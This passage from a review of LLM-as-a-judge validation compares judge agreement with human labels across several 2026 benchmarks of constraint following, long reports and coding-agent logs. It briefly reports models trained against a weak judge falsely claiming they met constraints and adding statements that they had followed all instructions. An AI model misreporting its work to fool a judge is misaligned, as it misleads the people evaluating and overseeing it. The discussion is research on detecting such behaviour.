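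The improvement from training is easier to interpret than the scores, because all four judges were scored on the same test. A gain of 0.21 is large on any of these readings. The comparison with o3-mini slightly favours the trained verifier, though, because the verifier's training and test labels come from the same collection. It could learn how these annotators interpret a criterion, while o3-mini had only the prompt. This helps in practice if a developer wants the annotators' interpretation, but the verifier's lead might disappear with labels from other people.

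The published test is also little help in judging the score that the benchmark reports. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of satisfied criteria, and these errors are independent, a flawless response passes all its criteria 68% of the time in the single-turn category, which has 7.4 criteria per prompt, and 60% of the time in the system-prompt category, which has 9.8. A difference in scores between categories could therefore come partly from the number of criteria. Comparing the judge with people on whole responses would show how large this effect is.

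A held-out sample also can't show how well a judge works once a model has trained against it. In an example from He and colleagues, the user wanted an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. A model trained with the untrained Maverick as its judge wrote the invitation, claimed it had used five, and then rewrote the whole text several times while announcing corrections. In other cases, models added statements that they had followed all the instructions. The researchers report that the trained verifier was harder to fool. They also added two criteria to every list to penalise such additions and cut-off responses.

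The invitation printed for the trained verifier is far cleaner, but it contains ten exclamation points, a mistake that a short program would have caught. It also capitalises "DRAGONS" in the one paragraph where the user asked for no capitals.

### The 176 continuations that people scored lower

People and a judge sometimes disagree because they apply different standards. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, June 2026) gives an example. Conditioning means steering a model towards or away from a topic or style, using methods such as prompting, further training or changing the model's internal activations. The researchers gave models short instructions such as "Describe a place" while steering them to write about carrots or golf.

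The open model OLMo2-32B rated each text from 0 to 2 on whether it included the topic, was fluent and followed the instruction. The researchers rated 1,200 randomly chosen texts using the same rating instructions, without knowing how each text had been produced. The table uses linear kappa, a version for ordered scores that counts a two-point difference twice as much as a one-point difference. The counts add up to 1,188.

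| Criterion | Linear kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the topic | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

Of the 371 disagreements about following the instruction, 176 were texts that the people gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Macocco and colleagues inspected these texts and found that most followed one pattern. When told to "Explain a belief", a model would write that a belief is a deep, personal conviction about a subject. The people rated this only weakly related to the instruction because they wanted an explanation of a particular belief, while the judge rated it strongly related. If the judge had given all 176 texts a 1, it would have matched the people's scores on 84% of the texts, about as often as on the other two criteria.

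The rating instructions partly support both sides. They tell the rater to consider only whether the text is related in topic to the instruction, and a definition of belief clearly is. But they also assign a 1 to any text that is only a "further specification of the instruction, rather than a genuine answer". This describes the disputed texts well, so the people applied the more specific rule correctly and the judge did not. However, the people had written the rule and knew which cases they had in mind. Outside raters given the same rating instructions might have disagreed with each other.

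The researchers all rated a further 30 texts, with an average kappa of 0.82. That figure averages over criteria as well as pairs of raters, so they may have agreed less on whether a text followed its instruction than on its fluency. The instructions given to the models were also ambiguous, since "Explain a belief" can reasonably mean either "explain what a belief is" or "choose a belief and explain it".

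Macocco and colleagues adapted their rating prompts from *AxBench* (2025), whose prompt for rating whether a text contains a concept asks for a short explanation before the score. They found that OLMo2-32B agreed better with people when it gave the score first, which goes against most of the evidence on reasoning. This order also cut the text the model had to generate from about 150 tokens to 10. They give no figures for the difference in agreement. If they chose the order using the same 1,200 human ratings, the published kappas are slightly too high.

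### What a validation report should state

The four studies leave out different things.

| | *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* | *SEQUOR* | He and colleagues | Macocco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 250 random responses | 500 constraints, answers written to obey or violate | Held-out set, size not stated | 1,200 random texts |
| Statistic | Not named | Accuracy for each kind of answer | "Average F1" | Linear kappa, with counts |
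| Share of violations | Not stated | Half, by design | Not stated | Not stated |
| Agreement between people | 0.94 | Not measured | Not stated | 0.82, averaged over criteria |
| Results by type | No | No | No | Yes, by criterion |

A report should explain how the researchers chose the sample, because that choice can change the result more than the judge does. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts and flags 50 violations. People check all 50 flags and a random 100 of the 950 passes. They confirm 40 of the flags and find ten violations among the passes. In the checked sample, the judge caught 40 of 50 violations, a recall of 80%. But the ten missed violations represent about 95 in the full set, so the judge's recall there is about 40 out of 135, or 30%. Checking a larger share of the flags than of the passes is a sensible way to find enough violations, if the researchers report the sampling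 rates and correct for them.

Readers also need the share of violations in the sample to work out the always-satisfied baseline and to see how precisely the sample can measure recall. If researchers add deliberate violations to a sample that has too few, they should report results for those and for natural violations separately.

Agreement between people should be measured on the same items as the judge's agreement with people, using the same statistic. At least some raters should not have written the rating instructions, because the writers can agree on a meaning that the text doesn't convey. Researchers should also report who labelled the sample, what information the labellers saw and how any scores were converted to yes or no.

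Reporting a judge's agreement with people by constraint type matters most when a benchmark compares types, as *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* does. If a judge is lenient about contradictions and strict about superlatives, models will appear good at the first and bad at the second. The simplest way to report agreement is to give four counts for each type: violations caught, violations missed, satisfied constraints passed and satisfied constraints flagged. Readers can then calculate accuracy, F1 or kappa.

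## Judging constraints on long reports and the work of coding agents

Most of the responses discussed so far would fit on a page or two. But language models also write long research reports and work as *agents*, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, and a log records every message, action and result.

Some constraints are still easy to check in such a log. If the agent had to run the tests at least once, the judge only has to find one test run. "Never edit a file without reading it first" is harder, because the judge has to check every edit. Suppose an agent makes 40 edits, reading the file before each one, and the judge has a 1% chance of misreading each edit. If these errors are independent, the judge wrongly reports a violation in 33% of such logs. Each check also depends on what happened earlier in the log. *OSWorld-Pro*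 (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, gives this dependence, which can span hundreds of steps, as one reason their work is hard to evaluate.

### How RuVerBench was built

In June 2026, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduced RuVerBench, which has 2,458 constraints. Of these, 1,615 are paired with research reports that average 7,100 tokens. The other 843 are paired with coding-agent logs, which average 49,400 tokens and run up to 180 turns.

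In one example, adapted from a real log, hidden instructions told an assistant to protect secret keys and not to mention this rule. When the user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule by name. The judge was asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting its hidden instructions. It wrongly answered yes because the key was safe.

The coding constraints come from *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 217 tasks and 7,098 yes/no checks, about 33 per task. Many of the checks come from system prompts, tool descriptions and project files, and apply throughout the task. Ding and colleagues considered their three judges reliable because the judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order. Judges that made the same mistakes would also produce similar rankings, so RuVerBench's human labels are a better test of reliability.

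Hired annotators and an internal group each labelled all of RuVerBench independently. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the constraints, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers rechecked the roughly 235 on which they disagreed. According to the final labels, 61% of the research constraints were violated but only 17% of the coding constraints. The researchers had removed ambiguous constraints, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given, so the set is probably somewhat easier to judge than the constraints found in ordinary use.

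### Scores of strong and weak judges

Each judge checked one constraint per call and gave a short justification. The scores are balanced accuracy, averaged over four types of constraint in each half of the benchmark.

| Judge (June 2026) | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
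| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 91.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 91.3 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored as well as people, and even the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was less than seven points behind. Judges' scores varied much more on coding logs, where GPT-5.4 beat the internal annotators but not the hired ones.

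The comparison favours the people because their labels produced the reference. They could lose points only where they disagreed, and each time one of them matched the reference.

The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored only 1.2 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B on reports and 3.4 points higher on logs. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model without a thinking mode, was close to guessing on reports. The researchers gave unreadable answers a random label, which may have contributed to its low score.

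A score of 89.4 can still mean many false alarms when violations are rare. If GPT-5.4 is equally accurate on satisfied and violated constraints, it catches about 130 of the 145 violations in the coding logs but also flags 74 satisfied constraints, so more than a third of its flags are wrong.

The strongest judges made different kinds of mistakes. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was too strict and often treated a rule as violated when the situation it covered had never come up. Ding and colleagues leave such constraints out of their scores, but RuVerBench's prompt allows only "success" or "fail". Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 more often overlooked a missing step. Gemini, for example, passed an agent that had edited a file without the required reading step, apparently because the agent had just created the file. On reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Opus was strict. One report described GitHub's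 filter for copied code, but Opus failed it for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary safeguard.

### Stricter and looser prompts

The researchers tested changes to the method on a fixed fifth of the benchmark, about 323 research constraints and 169 coding constraints. The coding part probably contains about 29 violations. If violations are equally common in all four types, the smallest type has about three, and changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall score by about four points. The standard deviation across repeated runs was about a point or less, but another sample of constraints could still give different results.

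The first test compared the normal prompt with a flexible one, which told the judge to accept equivalent wording, and a strict one, which told it to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. The table shows the changes in points and lists the judge that did best on coding logs first.

| Judge | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Logs, flexible | Logs, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
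| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that weaker judges are more sensitive to the wording. On coding logs, the two weakest judges changed the most on average, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost more under the strict prompt than gpt-oss-120b gained. On reports, Kimi changed the most and Qwen3.5-27B the least.

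Another explanation is that a strict prompt makes any judge mark more constraints as violated, which helps a lenient judge and hurts one that is already strict. Reporting violations caught and false alarms separately would show whether this happened.

### Several constraints in one call

Checking 33 constraints in separate calls means reading the log 33 times, or about 1.6 million tokens for a log of average length. Putting several constraints in one call would save most of those tokens. The table shows how grouping constraints this way changes the score compared with separate calls.

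| Judge | Reports, 2 per call | Reports, 3 | Reports, 4 | Logs, 2 per call | Logs, 3 | Logs, 4 | Logs, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

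On reports, the losses from judging several constraints in one call were mostly small, and they were smaller with four constraints per call than with three. On coding logs, the losses were far larger than those Pan and colleagues found on ordinary responses. The researchers suggest this is because the judge has to gather evidence for several decisions from tool calls, edits and repairs scattered over the same long log.

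It is plausible that judges do worse when one call contains several constraints, but the size of the drop is doubtful. If GLM-5.1 started near its full-benchmark score of 80.8, five constraints per call would lower its score to about 45. That is worse than guessing, and dividing a judge's attention shouldn't have that effect. The results are grouped by how many constraints each call contained, so some groups may have very few violations. Until someone repeats the test on a larger sample, separate calls are safer for logs, while small batches seem acceptable for reports.

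### Repeated votes

Majority voting helped more on coding logs than on reports, where no judge gained more than 1.2 points. The table shows the change on coding logs compared with a single vote.

| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
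| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Most of the gain came with the first three to five votes, as it had for GLM-4.6 on IF-RewardBench. For gpt-oss-120b, more votes eventually made the result worse, because voting also reinforces mistakes the model makes repeatedly. In nine separate runs, the model was wrong most of the time on 19.8% of the constraints. Within this group, a single vote was right on 10.5% of constraints, three votes on 6.5%, and nine votes on none, because the group was defined as those that most of the nine runs got wrong.

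Combining votes from different models might help more, since the models don't all tend to make the same errors, but the researchers did not test this. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on logs. The researchers call this surprisingly low, but it is still higher than chance. If two judges each erred independently on a tenth of the constraints, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the constraints that at least one got wrong.

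### Four measures on the same 200 logs

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with people on 200 randomly chosen logs of coding agents. Three annotators labelled each log on whether the agent read exactly the files it needed, followed its instructions, left its software environment intact and avoided wasting computing resources. Their majority vote decided each label. The table shows agreement with people, followed by kappa.

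| Judge (October 2026) | Files read | Instructions followed | Environment intact | Resources not wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues call agreement on the other three measures strong. They attribute the lower agreement on instructions to having to follow every action through a long log and work out whether the combined result meets the requirements.

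The high percentages for environment and resources don't show that the judges can detect violations, because the sample contained too few. The agreement and kappa figures are consistent only if the annotators found a single environment violation in the 200 logs and all three judges missed it. By the same calculation, there were three cases of wasted resources. Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught none of them, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught two and raised about 103 false alarms. Do and colleagues rightly note that rare violations also lower kappa. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports a similar gap between agreement and kappa on 1,917 agent logs. Its own check of whether the log supported an answer agreed with a judge on 77.6% of them, but kappa was only 0.09.

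The result for instructions is also worse than it looks, because the published figures imply that always giving the more common label would have matched people on between 75% and 86% of the logs, more than any of the three judges did. Only Gemini-3-Flash did better than chance. If failures were the less common label, it caught at least 70% of them but also rejected about 30% of the runs that people accepted.

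Different standards may explain part of the disagreement. The prompt told the judge to be strict and gave it a separate list of requirements, all of which the agent had to meet. According to the printed guidelines, the annotators received the user's instruction and the log. The judge could therefore fail a run over a requirement that the annotators weren't checking. Giving both the same list would show how much disagreement remains.

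### Length, steps or the kind of constraint

Length alone can't explain the gap in Do and colleagues' study, because the judges assessed all four measures on the same logs. The need to check the whole log can't explain it either. The question about files also required this, since reading any file outside the list counted as a violation, and Gemini-3-Flash still had a kappa of 0.85. But the prompt named the files, and each read left a clear entry in the log. For instructions, the judge had to decide whether the agent's work met several requirements and combine them into one verdict.

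In RuVerBench, judges' scores also depended on the kind of constraint. On the same set of reports, the median judge scored 94 on format but 87 on logic, which includes chains of reasoning and implied conditions. On coding logs, the median was about 81 for completing the task and 76 for following system and project rules. But the four strongest judges did better on rules than on task completion, so rules that apply throughout a log seem to be a problem mainly for weaker judges.

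Comparing reports with logs doesn't isolate the effect of length. The logs are seven times as long, but they also contain more steps and different constraints, and the internal annotators found them harder. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested length more directly by sorting the outputs within each of six datasets by length. The accuracy of four strong judges generally fell as outputs got longer in three datasets but did not consistently fall in the others. Those judges assessed overall quality or the correctness of an answer, not single constraints.

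The effect of the number of steps is even harder to isolate. Do and colleagues found that disagreements were concentrated in exceptionally long logs, but an agent that gets stuck also produces a long log. Ding and colleagues found that most models followed their instructions less well in longer sessions. Long logs may therefore contain more violations, so a judge that misses the same share of violations in every log would make more mistakes on long ones.

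Researchers could separate these causes by placing the same violation in a short log, a log lengthened by a few large files, and a log lengthened by many small, harmless steps, but none of these studies did so. The closest evidence comes from *LIFT*, in which judges did much better on ordinary responses when they saw only the part that a constraint applied to. That method is harder to use for a rule that covers the whole log, because every part of the log is relevant.
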